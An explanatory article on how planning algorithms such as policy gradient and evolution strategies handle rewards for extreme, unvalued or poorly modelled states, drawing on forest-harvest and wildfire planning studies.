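# Defining rewards for extreme states when a planning model is reliable only for reasonable policies

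## Planning models, policies and rewards

In automated planning, a computer chooses how to act on a system that changes over time, such as a reservoir, a fishery or a forest. People supply a model of how the system responds to actions and a rule that scores the results. An algorithm then tries many ways of acting in the model and keeps those that score well. Much of the vocabulary and many of the algorithms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that improves behaviour by scored trial and error.

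The scoring rule has to cover every outcome the algorithm may encounter, including catastrophes such as a destroyed forest, an empty fishery or a closed industry. Foresters who can price a cubic metre of timber may have no figure for the loss of the whole forest. Their simulators may also predict such a loss poorly, because they tend to be based on records of ordinary years. The same problem arises in fisheries and climate economics, but its parts are easiest to see in a managed forest.

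### States, actions and the planning model

Crowley, Nelson and Poole (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Despite the Trees*, ask the reader to imagine being head forester at a logging company in British Columbia. The company holds a government licence to log a region of up to several hundred thousand hectares. The government caps the annual cut, closes some areas to logging and limits how densely cut areas may cluster. It enforces these rules with fines and the threat of revoking the licence. The forester divides the region into cells and decides each year whether to clear-cut each one, thin it or leave it alone.

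The *state* is a full description of the modelled system at one time. For a forest, it lists the number, species and ages of the trees in each cell, and the level of pests there. An *action* is the forester's choices for one year, one for each cell. The *planning model* is the simulator or set of equations that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. In the standard framework, the Markov decision process, the prediction depends only on these two, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

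These lists grow very fast. Crowley and Poole (2011), in *Policy Gradient Planning for Environmental Decision Making with Existing Simulators*, consider a fairly small problem with 1,000 cells, ten yes-or-no features per cell and two possible actions in each. That gives $2^{1000}$ joint actions, or about $10^{301}$, and $2^{10{,}000}$ states, or about $10^{3010}$. No one can assign a value to each state individually, so the rewards must come from a formula, and its designers will have had only a tiny fraction of the states in mind when they wrote it.

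*BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) models a single stand of northern forest in far more physical detail. It describes the stand by its stem density, share of conifers, carbon stock and spread of trees over five age classes, along with climate and recent history. Once a year the manager adds or removes up to 100 stems per hectare and picks a target species mix, which gives 25 possible actions. The model then simulates a year of weather, snow, soil heat and growth in half-hour steps and returns the new state. One run covers fifty years.

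### Policies and policy space

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. For example, "clear-cut old pine when there are beetles in the next cell" is a policy. It can still be followed after a fire, whereas a scheduled action such as "clear-cut cell 40 in year seven" becomes useless if cell 40 burns in year six.

To let an algorithm work on policies, planners write them as formulas with adjustable weights. Crowley and his co-authors use this one for a single cell:

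$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta_a \cdot s}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b \cdot s}}$$

Here $s$ is the cell's list of features and $\theta_a$ is a list of weights, one per feature, for action $a$. Each action's score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and the exponentials turn the scores into probabilities. If clear-cutting scores 1, thinning 0 and leaving the cell alone 2, the policy clear-cuts the cell with probability 0.24, thins it with probability 0.09 and leaves it alone with probability 0.67.

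*Policy space* is the set of all policies the algorithm may consider, which here means every possible setting of the weights. Three actions and ten features give thirty weights, and each setting of the thirty is a complete way of running the forest. Nobody chooses these policies by hand or removes the absurd ones. If the weights for clear-cutting are high enough, the policy is to fell everything at once, and if the weights for leaving trees alone are high enough, it is never to cut again. A series of small changes to the weights can turn a moderate policy into either of these.

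### Reward and return

The *reward function* gives a number to each state and action. A forest reward might add the sale value of the timber and subtract penalties for beetles, for cutting neighbouring cells in the same year, or for large swings in the harvest. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, $R:\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}\to\mathbb{R}$, a map from pairs of state and action to real numbers. Some versions add the next state as a third input, but the difference doesn't matter here. A function of this type has a value for every pair, including pairs that no forester has considered.

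Even the ordinary part of a forest reward takes work to write down. Crowley and Poole point out that the objectives often exist only in scattered reports and studies, that hardly anyone has collected them all, and that strategic planners and people on the ground care about different ones.

One simulated history, from the starting state to the end of the planning period, is a *trajectory*. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

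$$R(k) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In this formula $k$ is the trajectory, $T$ the number of years, $r$ the reward for one year and $\gamma$ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and yearly rewards of 10, 10 and −50, the return is 10 + 9 − 40.5, or −21.5. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum finite over an endless future if the rewards are bounded, and it puts more weight on the near term. The second effect matters a good deal for forests, where plans cover decades or centuries. At a discount factor of 0.97, a loss in year 50 counts for 22 per cent of the same loss today, and a loss in year 100 for about 5 per cent.

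Fires, pests and the policy's own random choices mean that one policy can produce many different trajectories. A policy's score is therefore its *expected return*, the average of the returns weighted by how probable each trajectory is:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_k p(k \mid \pi)\, R(k), \qquad p(k \mid \pi) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The term $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the planning model's probability for the next state. Scoring a policy therefore requires people to make two separate claims, one about how forests behave ($P$) and one about what matters ($r$).

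### Searching with a simulator nobody opens

*Policy search* looks directly for weights that make $J$ large. In forestry the planner can rarely do this by algebra, because the transition probabilities $P$ are implicit in large programs that specialists have built up over years, rather than written as equations. Crowley and his co-authors therefore treat the simulator as a black box. The algorithm passes in a state and an action and gets back a next state, without using any information about how the simulator computed it.

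The algorithm draws an action from the current policy, the simulator returns the next state, and the reward function scores that step. This repeats until the end of the planning period. After one or more of these histories, the algorithm adds up the returns and adjusts the weights so that actions from high-scoring histories become more probable, then repeats the process with the new policy. Crowley and Poole ran this procedure with the Forest Service Spatial Analysis Model, a harvest simulator that the British Columbia Forest Service uses to study the effects of different cutting levels. They replaced the part that selects cells for cutting with their own policy and kept nearly everything else. Each policy took about 18 hours to produce.

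Foresters built such tools for human planners, who enter a harvest level, look at the result and try another. Presumably most of the levels they enter are ones that a reasonable person might adopt. Crowley remarks in a 2011 thesis, *Equilibrium policy gradients for spatiotemporal planning*, that existing forestry simulators often do not suit automated planning. An algorithm does not screen out unreasonable requests, and only a low score steers it away from a bad policy. It also makes too many requests for a forester to check the results for implausible forests. The main training runs of Dsouza and colleagues cover 6,000 histories of fifty years each, or 300,000 simulated years.

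### The problem as Crowley, Nelson and Poole stated it

In their 2009 paper, the three researchers built a small forest simulator and wrote a reward function for it, but warned that the function was not equally well defined everywhere. Their example was the policy of never cutting any trees, which brings in no revenue while the company still pays salaries and licence fees. The reward function gave this policy a poor score, but they considered the policy much worse than the score indicated because it would mean the end of the forest industry. They wrote that modellers were unwilling even to assign a utility to that situation, or to the opposite extreme, in which loggers fell every tree and destroy the ecosystem.

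They drew the general conclusion that a modeller can define rewards accurately within "reasonable" regions of policy space, but that rewards "must still be defined at all points to serve as a signal" for the search. The quotation marks around "reasonable" are in the original, and the paper does not specify where the reasonable regions end or why the modellers refused. The modellers may have thought the question improper or beyond their authority, or they may never have needed an answer because no plan they expected to recommend came near those outcomes. The reason matters because a modeller who has never needed a number might produce one if asked, while one who thinks the question improper will not.

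An outcome of this kind is an *unvalued state*, meaning that no modeller or stakeholder has assigned it a utility. The model can still compute a reward for it. In the 2009 model, the reward formula kept adding up salaries and licence fees after the industry had effectively ceased to exist, and it returned a total that nobody was prepared to endorse.

### Unvalued states and badly modelled states

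The 2009 passage is about the value of extreme states and does not discuss whether the simulator predicts them correctly. These are separate questions, because a state can be hard to value but easy to predict, or the reverse.

Suppose a policy leads to an ordinary future worth 100 with probability 0.95 and to collapse with probability 0.05. Its expected return is $95 + 0.05x$, where $x$ is the return if collapse occurs. If nobody will specify $x$, the collapse state is unvalued. If the true probability of collapse is 0.3 but the simulator produces 0.05, the model is wrong, however carefully people have chosen $x$. Field data can correct the probability but cannot establish what the end of an industry is worth, though consulting the people affected might.

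The never-cut policy leads to a state that is well modelled but unvalued. The simulator correctly predicts a harvest of zero in every year, but its forecast does not include a judgement of how bad a permanent harvest of zero would be.

BoreaRL contains the reverse case. One of its two objectives is to store carbon, so more carbon is better. But the simulated forest can accumulate more carbon than Dsouza and colleagues consider realistic. To discourage this, they say, they subtract a penalty that grows with the excess above 15 kilograms per square metre in living biomass, or 20 in the soil. A stand 3 kilograms per square metre over the biomass limit loses 0.1 on a yearly scale that runs from −1 to 1. The problem is that such a forest probably could not exist, not that anyone thinks it would be a disaster. The penalty corrects for a flaw in the model through the reward function, and practitioners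 do this often enough that a penalty in somebody's code is poor evidence of what that person values.

Felling the entire forest raises both difficulties, because the modellers would not put a value on it and there is good reason to distrust the forecast. In the 2009 simulator, young trees replace the old after a clear-cut, so a forest felled in one year would presumably begin to grow back in the next. But replanting takes nurseries, crews and money, and it is not obvious who would provide them if the whole forest had been cut. This replacement rule is sensible for a company that cuts a few cells a year, which is surely the case it was written for.

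The two difficulties can generally be expected to occur together, because states that nobody has valued are mostly states that nobody has seen, and a model has little data on those. Murphy describes how this can mislead a policy when the model is learned from recorded data. The policy may query the model at a state for which there are no data, the prediction may then be unreliable, and the policy learns the wrong thing. Simulators built by hand contain more theory and may extrapolate better, but their builders also had to tune them to some set of known cases.

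*Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) compared original estimates of the weight of fish in the sea for 230 fisheries with later assessments' figures for the same years. The original estimates were generally too high for overfished stocks. Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, describe the estimates for sustainably fished stocks as more or less accurate, and add that the recoveries reported for overfished stocks were often inaccurate. The comparison is limited as evidence about planning because it tests estimates of how many fish there were, not forecasts of what a new policy would do. The later figures also come from models, though they draw on more years of data. Still, the errors were larger for the stocks in trouble, and a planner who relied on the original estimates would have thought depleted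 stocks were further from collapse than they were.

The *reliable region* of policy space is the set of policies whose consequences the model predicts well and whose outcomes the reward function scores accurately. It is narrower than the "reasonable" regions of the 2009 paper, which concern only the reward. Its boundary can't be read from the weights $\theta$ or the score $J$, and the computer reports expected returns in the same form for policies inside and outside the region.

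## Why policy search needs a reward in every state it can reach

A return is a sum of yearly rewards, so if one year in a fifty-year history has no reward, the return for the whole history is undefined. Leaving that year out of the sum doesn't help, because it gives the same total as a reward of zero.

An undefined reward can also spread through a computer's calculations. Standard floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN or "not a number", for results such as the square root of −1. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the documentation for the reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, gives the example of adding 1 to a NaN, which produces another NaN without any warning. Such values can spread unnoticed during training until every number in the model is undefined or infinite. A forest planner who left one kind of year without a reward could lose an 18-hour run this way.

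### The policy-gradient estimate

Crowley and colleagues use a method called *policy gradient*. It estimates how the expected return would change if each weight in the policy changed slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction of increase. Since the expected return is a sum over possible histories $k$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, p(k \mid \theta)\, R(k) = \sum_k p(k \mid \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(k \mid \theta)\, R(k)$$

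The second step uses the fact that the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the original quantity divided by that quantity. It turns the expression into an average weighted by probability, which the planner can estimate by simulating some histories and averaging over them. The logarithm turns a history's probability, which is a product, into a sum, and the simulator's terms drop out because they do not depend on the weights. With $K$ as the set of simulated histories, this leaves

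$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} R(k) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The inner sum is the change in the weights that would make the actions in that history more probable. The formula multiplies this change by the return $R(k)$, the only term that measures how good or bad the history was. A history with a high return shifts the weights strongly towards its own actions, and one with a negative return shifts them away from those actions.

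Suppose a policy clear-cuts a cell with probability 0.24 and leaves its trees alone with probability 0.67. If it clear-cuts the cell and the history has return $R$, then for a feature with value 1, this choice contributes $0.76R$ to the gradient for the clear-cutting weight and $-0.67R$ to the gradient for the weight for leaving trees alone. Both contributions are undefined if $R$ is undefined.

The search will meet absurd histories because these policies consist of exponentials, which are never zero, so every action has some probability however low its score. Crowley and Poole rely on this property in their method because it guarantees that sampling can eventually produce every combination of actions across the forest. In a test forest of five cells, each with a 0.24 probability of being clear-cut in a given year, all five are cut in the same year about once in 1,250 simulated years. A search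 can also start at an extreme. In one set of trials, Crowley and colleagues started with a policy of doing nothing in every cell, one of the two situations to which modellers would not assign a utility.

### How a bad state lowers the value of earlier ones

Many planning algorithms do not wait for whole histories. They compute a *value* for each state, meaning the expected return from that state onwards, and use the *Bellman equation*, which relates a state's value to the values of the states that can follow it:

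$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Suppose an overcut forest earns a reward of 1 this year, then collapses with probability 0.2 or recovers to a future worth 10. An ordinary forest also earns 1, then becomes overcut with probability 0.1 or continues to a future worth 10. Let the discount factor be 0.97 and let $U$ be the value of collapse. If $U = 0$, the overcut forest is worth 8.76 and the ordinary one 10.58. If $U = -1000$, they are worth −185.24 and −8.24. The ordinary forest has only a 2 per cent chance of collapsing within two years, yet its value depends heavily on $U$. Without $U$, we can't compute the value of either forest, or of any earlier state from which the policy can reach them.

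*Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that explores a growing tree of possible futures, passes values back in a similar way. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2021) explains that each round ends with the algorithm adding the reward from the end of a simulated future to the record of every choice that led there. One unscored ending would therefore affect the records of all those choices.

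### Searches that score whole policies

*Black-box search* tries complete policies, gets one score for each, and uses the scores to choose which to try next. It uses neither the gradient formula nor the Bellman equation. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the current policy's weights to make many variants, runs each variant through a full simulation, then moves the weights towards the variants that scored well. The algorithm uses only the return from each simulation. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies this kind of search to language models with billions of weights.

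Random changes to the weights can easily produce extreme policies. When Salimans and colleagues trained policies to play Atari video games, the random variants in some games tended to take one particular action whatever was on the screen. In forestry, the equivalent would be a policy that cuts every cell or never cuts any.

In *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) search for rules on when to fight lightning fires in an Oregon forest. Their program, SMAC, tests ten policies in each round. It chooses five that look promising based on earlier scores and five at random, so it can still test policies similar to ones that scored poorly. The paper defines the planning problem from the start as having a finite reward for every state and action.

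According to AutoML's *Abstract serial runner*, the current version of SMAC treats a trial result that is infinite or not a number as a crash and replaces it with a preset "crash cost". That cost is infinity unless the user sets another value, according to AutoML's *Source code for smac.scenario*. A planner who wants a finite score for policies with such results still has to choose one.

### A policy that may clear-cut everything

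Suppose a policy fells the whole forest with probability $p$ and otherwise manages it normally. Normal management has a return of 10, and collapse is worth $U$. The expected return and its slope are

$$J(p) = (1-p)\cdot 10 + pU, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dp} = U - 10$$

If the reward function counts only timber sales, selling every tree at once might give $U = 40$. The slope is then +30, and the search raises $p$ until the policy fells the forest every time. With $U = 0$ the slope is −10, and with $U = -1000$ it is −1010, so the search lowers $p$ in both cases. The direction depends only on whether $U$ is above or below 10. If $U$ is undefined, the slope is too, and the search has no basis for raising or lowering $p$.

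Returns vary more from one history to the next when $U$ is further from 10. Their standard deviation is $|U-10|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p = 0.01$, it is about 1 if $U = 0$ and about 100 if $U = -1000$. A batch of 100 histories has a 37 per cent chance of containing no collapses, in which case the average return is 10 whatever $U$ is. With one collapse, the average is 9.9 for $U = 0$ and −0.1 for $U = -1000$. With two, the averages are 9.8 and −10.2 respectively.

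This noise does little harm to the choice of $p$ itself, because the slope grows in the same proportion, but it does more harm to the policy's other choices. Salimans and colleagues give an approximation in which the variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to the variance of the return, so a rare disaster with a huge penalty adds noise to the estimate for every weight. Suppose more frequent thinning would raise the return by 0.5. To estimate an average return with a standard error of 0.25, half that gain, a planner needs about 16 histories when the standard deviation is 1 and about 160,000 when it is 100. The main BoreaRL training runs cover 6,000 histories.

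A common remedy is to subtract a constant, the *baseline*, from every return. This does not bias the estimate, because the probabilities of all histories add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the constant contributes nothing on average. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the best constant baseline is the long-run average reward in the limit where the estimate's bias from discounting goes to zero. But a baseline lowers the returns from normal management and collapse by the same amount, so the gap of 1,010 between them remains. Crowley and colleagues also use a rule called Rprop, which takes the direction of each step from the gradient and sets its length separately. A penalty of −1000 then does not produce enormous steps, though noise can still make a step go in the wrong direction.

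Discarding a history that nobody can score has the same effect as setting its return equal to the baseline, because either way it contributes zero to the policy gradient. With no baseline, discarding collapses therefore amounts to setting $U = 0$. If the baseline is the average return of the scored histories, which is 10 here, it amounts to setting $U = 10$. The slope is then zero, so the policy does not move away from felling the whole forest.

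### States that no sampled policy reaches

Policy search reads the reward only in states that its simulated histories visit, so it needs less than Crowley and colleagues required when they wrote that rewards must be defined "at all points". Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, where the training procedure scores only the answers that the current model produces. A planner can leave a state without a reward if no history will ever enter it.

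The rules of a simulator can keep policy search from reaching some states. The simulator that Crowley and Poole use does not cut trees that are in reserves or too young, so the search never reaches a forest with its reserves felled. Those rules do not prevent collapse, however. If the harvest is fixed at 200,000 cubic metres a year, the simulator cuts as much as it can until the forest population collapses. The range of available policies can exclude other states. The policies of McGregor and colleagues decide only whether to fight a fire or let it burn, and a separate scheduler sets the timber harvest under existing forestry regulations, so no setting of the policy weights can call for felling every tree.

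The planning model determines which states the search can reach, and the model may differ from the real forest. The 2009 simulator replants land after a clear-cut, so permanently bare land presumably never occurs in it. Modellers could penalise that outcome by any amount without changing the result of the search.

Other states are possible but very unlikely. In a forest of 1,880 cells, the size Crowley and Poole used, an independent clear-cutting probability of 0.24 per cell gives a chance of about $10^{-1165}$ that all of them are cut in one year. A simulation will never sample that in practice, but the search keeps changing the probabilities. If it raises the probability per cell to 0.999, the chance becomes about 15 per cent a year. Rare states can still need rewards even when the policy stays the same, since an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance in each history has a 99.75 per cent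 chance of occurring at least once in 6,000 histories.

### When a ranking is enough

A modeller who will not put a number on collapse may still agree that it is worse than every other outcome. This can be enough if each policy leads with certainty to one known history, because the planner can rank the histories and choose the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that any set of numbers in the right order then represents the preferences equally well. Crowley and Poole note that the best environmental models are often deterministic, but their search reintroduces chance by choosing actions at random.

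When chance is involved, the distances between the outcomes' values matter as well as their order. The encyclopedia compares two gambles at even odds, one between outcomes valued at 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes valued at 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

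Suppose a cautious forest policy always returns 10, while a bolder one returns 11 with probability 0.99 and ends in collapse with probability 0.01. Collapse ranks last whether it is worth 0 or −1000, but the better policy depends on which value is used. At 0, the bolder policy has an expected return of 10.89 and beats the cautious one, but at −1000 its expected return is 0.89 and it loses. Decision theorists measure how much better one outcome is than another by asking which gambles a person would accept. Here they would ask what chance of collapse the person would accept for a return of 11 instead of 10. A modeller who thinks it improper to put a value on the end of an industry will probably object to that question as well.

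Some algorithms use only the ranks of scores. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011) replaces scores with ranks, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the search. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) describes this as common practice. Collapse could then be worth −1000 or −1,000,000 and the weights would move in the same way. Salimans and colleagues use ranks to remove the influence of outliers, but in forest planning the outliers may be the collapses. If the algorithm ranks single histories, the bolder policy beats the cautious one 99 times out of 100, and its one collapse counts only as a single last place.

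Joppen and Fürnkranz consider a medical treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Their basic ordinal algorithm chooses whichever option wins more often in direct comparison, so it prefers a treatment that cures just over half the patients to no treatment, even if the other 49 per cent die. With numerical rewards, enough cured patients can make up for a death and keep the average positive, which *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives as a reason for using ranks. Joppen and Fürnkranz therefore add a version with several levels of comparison. The user can put death on the first level, and the algorithm then rejects treatments that are significantly worse on that level before it considers smaller differences. The user doesn't have to give death a numerical value, but must judge that it belongs on a level of its own. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee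 the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) traces planning from orderings back to work by Mitten in 1974, and examines when such a problem cannot be turned into one of maximising reward.

Crowley and Poole use ranks in a more limited way. Their gradient estimate uses the five highest-scoring histories so far and the latest one. A collapse whose return is too low for the top five affects only one update, so its exact return hardly matters. If its return were high enough for the top five, it would stay in the estimate and keep moving the policy towards collapse.

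### Why one score for every disaster gives no way out

If the modellers agree to score every kind of collapse at −1000, a search that begins with normal management will tend to move away from collapse. But if the search begins among policies that always destroy the forest, every history returns −1000. The update from each history then discourages the actions in it with equal weight, and the updates cancel on average. With a baseline of −1000, every update is exactly zero.

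Researchers who train language models have studied this effect in GRPO, an algorithm that produces a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. *ExTra* (2026) proves that if every answer in the group gets the same reward, the part of the gradient that comes from rewards is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the gradient's size scales with the standard deviation of the rewards, and that the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers are wrong. Razin and colleagues prove that learning can be very slow even when the reward ranks every answer correctly, if the answers the model is likely to give all score about the same. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the rewards, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times as long.

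Sampling more histories only partly solves the problem. When the clear-cut policy has $p = 0.999$, about one history in a thousand includes normal management, so a batch of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. A larger batch would make that less likely. But *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) reports an experiment in a small grid world that used exact gradients, with no sampling noise. The search could still stall at a poor policy, because the score around it was almost flat and a band of worse policies lay between it and the best one. Black-box search has the same weakness, since it can improve only if some of its random variants score better than others.

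The reward has to vary inside a bad region to lead a search out of it. The 2009 forest reward penalised the squared deviation from a desired tree density. If the penalty for bare ground is scaled to 1, the penalty is 0.81 at a tenth of the desired density and 0.25 at half. Below the desired density, every additional tree improves the reward, most of all where the forest is barest. This gives the search a direction even from a felled forest, but it also fixes how much worse one ruined forest is than another, although the modellers had been unwilling to put a value on either.

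## Forest and wildfire planning: what happened at the extremes

### Doing nothing in a small forest

Crowley and colleagues listed five terms for their 2009 reward: the density penalty, a value for each tree cut, a penalty proportional to overcutting, a penalty proportional to the number of trees that mountain pine beetles killed, and the fixed costs of maintaining the forest. They added the fixed costs "to inhibit a strategy of no cutting at all".

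Fixed costs probably don't discourage a policy of never cutting. If the company pays the same salaries and fees whatever it cuts, the costs lower every policy's return by the same amount and leave the order of the policies unchanged. They also drop out of the gradient, because Crowley and colleagues subtract a baseline from each return. The timber revenue that the company gives up is the real penalty for never cutting.

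The paper treats doing nothing as much worse than its score suggests, because doing so would end the forest industry, which by the paper's figures produced 12 per cent of British Columbia's gross domestic product and employed around 200,000 people. None of the reward's five terms covers jobs or anyone outside the company. The experiments also ran for only five or ten time steps, whereas strategic plans cover decades or centuries. Over five years, the reward is the same whether the company resumes cutting in year six or never does.

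The experiments compared *explicit* and *abstract* policies. An explicit policy has separate weights for every cell and time step, so it can specify that cell 5 is always clear-cut in year three. An abstract policy has one set of weights per time step, shared by all cells. In the first experiment, with five cells and five time steps, each of 20 trials began with a policy of doing nothing, simulated 200 histories and updated the weights after every five histories. The abstract policy consistently earned more. A conference poster by Crowley and colleagues plots the total rewards on an axis from −13 million to −4 million, so even the best results were negative. Doing nothing and the best plans both fall within that range, so the reward function separated them by at most nine million.

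A second experiment used 20 cells and ten time steps. Its starting policy left a cell alone with probability 0.80, clear-cut it with probability 0.15 and thinned it with probability 0.05. The search with the abstract policy ended with even less cutting, apart from an increase in steps seven and eight, so it moved towards the extreme whose score the modellers distrusted. Light cutting may well be the right plan for such a forest, but the reward function is little help in deciding when a plan cuts too little.

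By contrast, the explicit policy cut much more, always took the same action in a given cell at a given step, and kept doing so despite large penalties for overcutting. Crowley and colleagues explain that the search weights past histories by their probability under the current policy. Once a policy has become deterministic, changing the action in a single cell only lowers its expected value. The abstract policy has far fewer deterministic versions to get stuck in, and those, such as cutting everything or nothing, score very badly.

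The modellers had set a penalty for overcutting, and the explicit search incurred it year after year, so this failure did not happen because the reward left a state without a value. The trials also provide little evidence about model error, because the researchers based their starting forests on typical conditions in British Columbia but did not check the simulator's forecasts for a felled or abandoned forest.

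### Which rewards emptied the forest

Crowley and Poole replaced the home-made simulator with the British Columbia Forest Service's own model in 2011. Their test forest had 1,880 cells, and each year the policy chose whether to cut each one. They wrote three reward functions, all of which paid for the volume harvested and penalised cutting in adjacent cells. The functions differed in what they tried to keep steady:

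- The *Harvest Volume Reward* (HVR) penalised irregular harvests.
- The *Available Volume Reward* (AVR) penalised irregularity in the volume of timber available for harvest.
- The *Harvest and Available Volume Reward* (HAVR) penalised both.

The paper compares the resulting policies with two fixed harvest targets over 50 years.

| Plan | Total harvest (m³) | Average per year (m³) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
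| HAVR | 817,456 | 16,000 | Sustainable |
| AVR | 1,765,900 | 35,000 | Sustainable |
| HVR | 4,915,846 | 98,000 | Unsustainable |
| Fixed target of 100,000 m³ a year | 5,000,000 | 100,000 | Unsustainable |
| Fixed target of 200,000 m³ a year | 6,038,651 | 121,000 | Unsustainable |

The published table must have swapped the last two totals by mistake, since 100,000 cubic metres a year for 50 years is five million. The higher target required ten million, but the simulated forest supplied only 60 per cent of that before the trees ran short.

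HVR produced almost the same total as the lower fixed target. Its reward doesn't include the trees still standing, and a company can take a steady harvest from a shrinking forest for a long time before there is too little left to cut and the penalty for irregularity begins. By year 50 the decline under HVR was starting to level off, but Crowley and Poole still classed the plan as unsustainable. Forest depletion had been left out of the reward, though nobody had refused to value it, and in these runs a penalty on changes in available timber was enough to correct the omission.

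AVR kept the forest's volume up by alternating large cuts with years of light cutting. HAVR, which also had to keep the harvest regular, cut less than half as much. Crowley and Poole say that a fixed target of around 30,000 cubic metres a year would have left a similar forest, and that a person could have found that target by hand in a case this simple.

Their poster on the same work extends the horizon to 100 years and shows one AVR run in which the "forest population collapses completely". Two HAVR plans, one cautious and one more aggressive, remained sustainable for the whole century. So although AVR can produce a sustainable plan, it does not reliably prevent collapse.

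The collapsed run is puzzling because AVR penalises the kind of variation it produced. The standard deviation of the available volume was about 1.13 million cubic metres in that run, against 411,000 in the AVR run that didn't collapse. The poster doesn't give the two plans' returns, so at least two explanations are possible. The search, which made only ten updates, may have stopped at a bad policy, or the reward for timber may have outweighed the penalty. If the penalty depends on changes from one year to the next, it also stops once the trees have gone, because an empty forest doesn't change.

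One or two runs per reward are weak evidence, and luck in the search may account for much of the difference between rewards. On the poster, for example, available volume varied less under HVR, with a standard deviation of 249,000, than in the surviving AVR run, although only AVR penalised that variation.

Crowley and Poole switched off the simulator's pest component for these experiments, so the verdict "sustainable" also doesn't account for beetle damage. In the 2009 paper, Crowley and colleagues reported that mountain pine beetles had destroyed over half of the province's harvestable pine in 15 years, helped by the large number of older trees. The AVR and HAVR policies strongly favoured leaving high-volume cells uncut. If those cells held old pine, the plans that looked safest in the simulator could have been the most vulnerable to a real outbreak.

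In *Using Equilibrium Policy Gradients for Spatiotemporal Planning in Forest Ecosystem Management*, Crowley (2014) returned to a forest of 1,880 locations and tested various value models and constraints. Crowley mentions employment and ecosystem sustainability as things a planner could include in the reward. Crowley was then at Oregon State University, where computer scientists and foresters were building a planning system for wildfires.

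### When letting every fire burn scored best

Land managers in the United States put out the vast majority of wildfires. In *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization*, McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues (2015) used a simulator to compare suppressing every fire with letting every fire burn. To their surprise, letting every fire burn scored better, and it also beat policies that chose which fires to fight. They could not yet say why, but suggested that either the model balanced the rewards badly or the best policy was the opposite of current practice.

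The comparison was a trial of MDPVIS, a program they had built for inspecting planning models. It displays many simulated histories at once and lets the user pick out unusual ones. According to the public demonstration of MDPVIS, the wildfire reward is the volume of timber harvested minus the money spent fighting fires.

When McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues looked only at the largest fires, they found that these fires increased the harvest reward, as they report in a longer account, *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*. In the model, the maximum allowable harvest depends on how fast the trees are growing. A large fire made room for a burst of new growth, which raised the limit. Without large fires, growth stayed slow and the limit stayed low, so a burned forest could earn more reward than a protected one.

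Later findings suggest that this may not be a loophole in the reward, although it looks like one. After fixing several bugs, the researchers found that the choice of policy had a significant effect on harvests only when old trees that had stopped growing dominated the landscape, which rarely happened in the model. If the harvest is nearly the same either way, fighting a fire adds cost and brings in nothing, so letting it burn is always better. The researchers then used the program with other simulators of federal land and concluded that the result was "faithful to real world tradeoffs".

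That conclusion applies only to the quantities in the reward, which on the demonstration page are timber and firefighting costs. Smoke, burned houses and deaths have no effect on the score. A manager who objects to letting every fire burn may accept the forecast and still think the reward omits most of what matters.

The same trial uncovered real errors in the model. Fires were not spreading east or south from where they started. The researchers could see this only in the largest fires, because rectangular blocks of harvested land hid the odd shape of smaller ones. The weather also changed slightly with the policy, because the program drew random numbers in an order that depended on the policy's actions. A search could therefore favour a policy that had merely been given good weather. And the researchers could easily improve on the computer's policies by adjusting the weights by hand, probably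 because of a division by zero in the search program.

### Questions for testing a planning model

McGregor and colleagues used the wildfire work and interviews with other researchers to write 26 questions, in six groups, for people who test such models. Several of the questions are directly relevant to extreme states.

| Group | Question | How the user checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | Do the rewards reflect what stakeholders prefer? | Examine the rewards in individual histories |
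| Outliers | Does the policy take improper advantage of a modelling choice? | Explore, since nobody can foresee the problem |
| Outliers | Are the most extreme changes of state realistic? | Display only the most extreme ones |
| Partition | Does a policy with a better average carry a higher risk of catastrophe? | Compare histories from both policies |
| Optimization | Can a person do better than the computer's policy? | Change the policy's weights and simulate again |
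| Uncertainty | How widely do states vary at a given time? | View charts of the percentiles over time |
| Sensitivity | Do small changes in the parameters lead to different policies? | Change them and run the search again |

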